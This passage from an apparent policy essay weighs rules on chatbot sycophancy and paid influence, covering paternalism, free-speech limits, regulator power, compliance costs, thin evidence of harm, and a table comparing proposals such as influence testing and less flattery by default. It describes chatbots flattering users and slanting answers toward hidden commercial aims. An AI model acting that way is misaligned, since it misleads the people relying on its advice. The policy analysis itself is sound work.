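One objection is that such rules are paternalistic, because adults are entitled to choose flattering or one-sided advice, just as they may choose flattering friends. A default that users can change largely meets this objection, but a compulsory pause does not. CFG makes the objection harder to answer by asking the EU to define vulnerability as something every user has to some degree. This is probably true as psychology, since anyone can be tired or lonely. But if everyone is vulnerable, a legislator could justify almost any restriction on adults as protection. The Digital Fairness Act would be narrower, counting personal circumstances only when they are serious enough to impair judgement.

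Free expression is a bigger obstacle in the United States. JCOTS reports a continuing debate over whether the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech, and whether users have a right to receive it. It advises legislators to regulate design features rather than content. That distinction is hard to apply to sycophancy, which results from training but consists entirely of what the chatbot says. A rule requiring chatbots to avoid flattery by default might survive a First Amendment challenge where a ban would not, since users could still choose to receive it.

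Rules about balance also give power to the state. An official who decides what counts as a fair answer on immigration can favour the government, and the next government inherits that power. CETEP wants the EU to widen its definition of manipulation to include "careless influence", which means influencing people in pursuit of a goal without caring whether they see the reasons, and neglecting truthfulness, transparency and due care. This could cover unintended flattery, but it would also let regulators decide how careful political speech has to be. Publishing assistants' political leanings is safer, although whoever picks the test questions still has some power. Euro NCAP, which rates car safety, spreads this kind of power across a board of governments, motoring organisations, consumer groups and insurers.

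Compliance costs favour large firms. Suppose a regulator requires influence trials on 50 questions, with 800 people each at €25 a person. The trials would cost €1 million, which is one cent per user for a company with 100 million users and €100 per user for a start-up with 10,000. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, makes a similar complaint about the Digital Fairness Act, citing overlapping requirements and legal uncertainty (EUbusiness, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Exempting companies below a set number of users would solve most of this problem for influence tests.

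Supporters of regulation admit that the evidence on long-term harm is thin. JCOTS finds little scientific evidence of general causal links between chatbots' design features and emotional harm. It recommends legislating anyway, because some users have suffered extreme harm and because waiting for proof delayed action on social media. It also recommends that the legislature review the collected data after a year. Legislating first and reviewing later is reasonable for reporting duties and crisis procedures. It is less convincing for restrictions on ordinary advice, because a mistaken rule would also do harm and the people left without an answer would be hard to count.

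### Comparing the proposals

The ratings in this table are judgements, based on the experiments and on how each rule would work.

| Proposal | Evidence that it would help | Ease of enforcement | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish tests of influence | Strong that leans can matter, none that publishing reduces them | Easy for replies, slower for trials with people | Nothing |
| Ban paid influence in answers | Fairly strong, from trials of advisers with hidden aims | Moderate, through contracts and company records | Little |
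| General duty of loyalty | Weak | Hard, except for conflicts of interest | Little |
| Less sycophancy by default | Fairly strong on the harm, untested as a rule | Moderate, with standard tests | Little, if they can switch |
| Compulsory pauses and notices | Mixed for pauses, weak for notices | Easy | Time and attention |
| Ban on claiming a licence | Limited | Easy | Nothing |
| Broad ban on professional advice | Weak | Hard, because the boundary is unclear | A great deal |
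| Collective claims | Depends on trials that few have run | Slow, through the courts | Perhaps some frank advice |

Testing deserves priority because several of the other rules depend on it. A regulator needs a measure of sycophancy before it can require less of it, and a court needs population-level results before it can award collective damages. The ban on paid influence doesn't have to wait for testing, since it addresses an ordinary conflict of interest and will be easiest to pass before companies depend on the income. Neither rule would guarantee that Ruth hears about working from Leeds, but if her assistant left that option out of nine replies in ten, a published test could let people outside the company find out.
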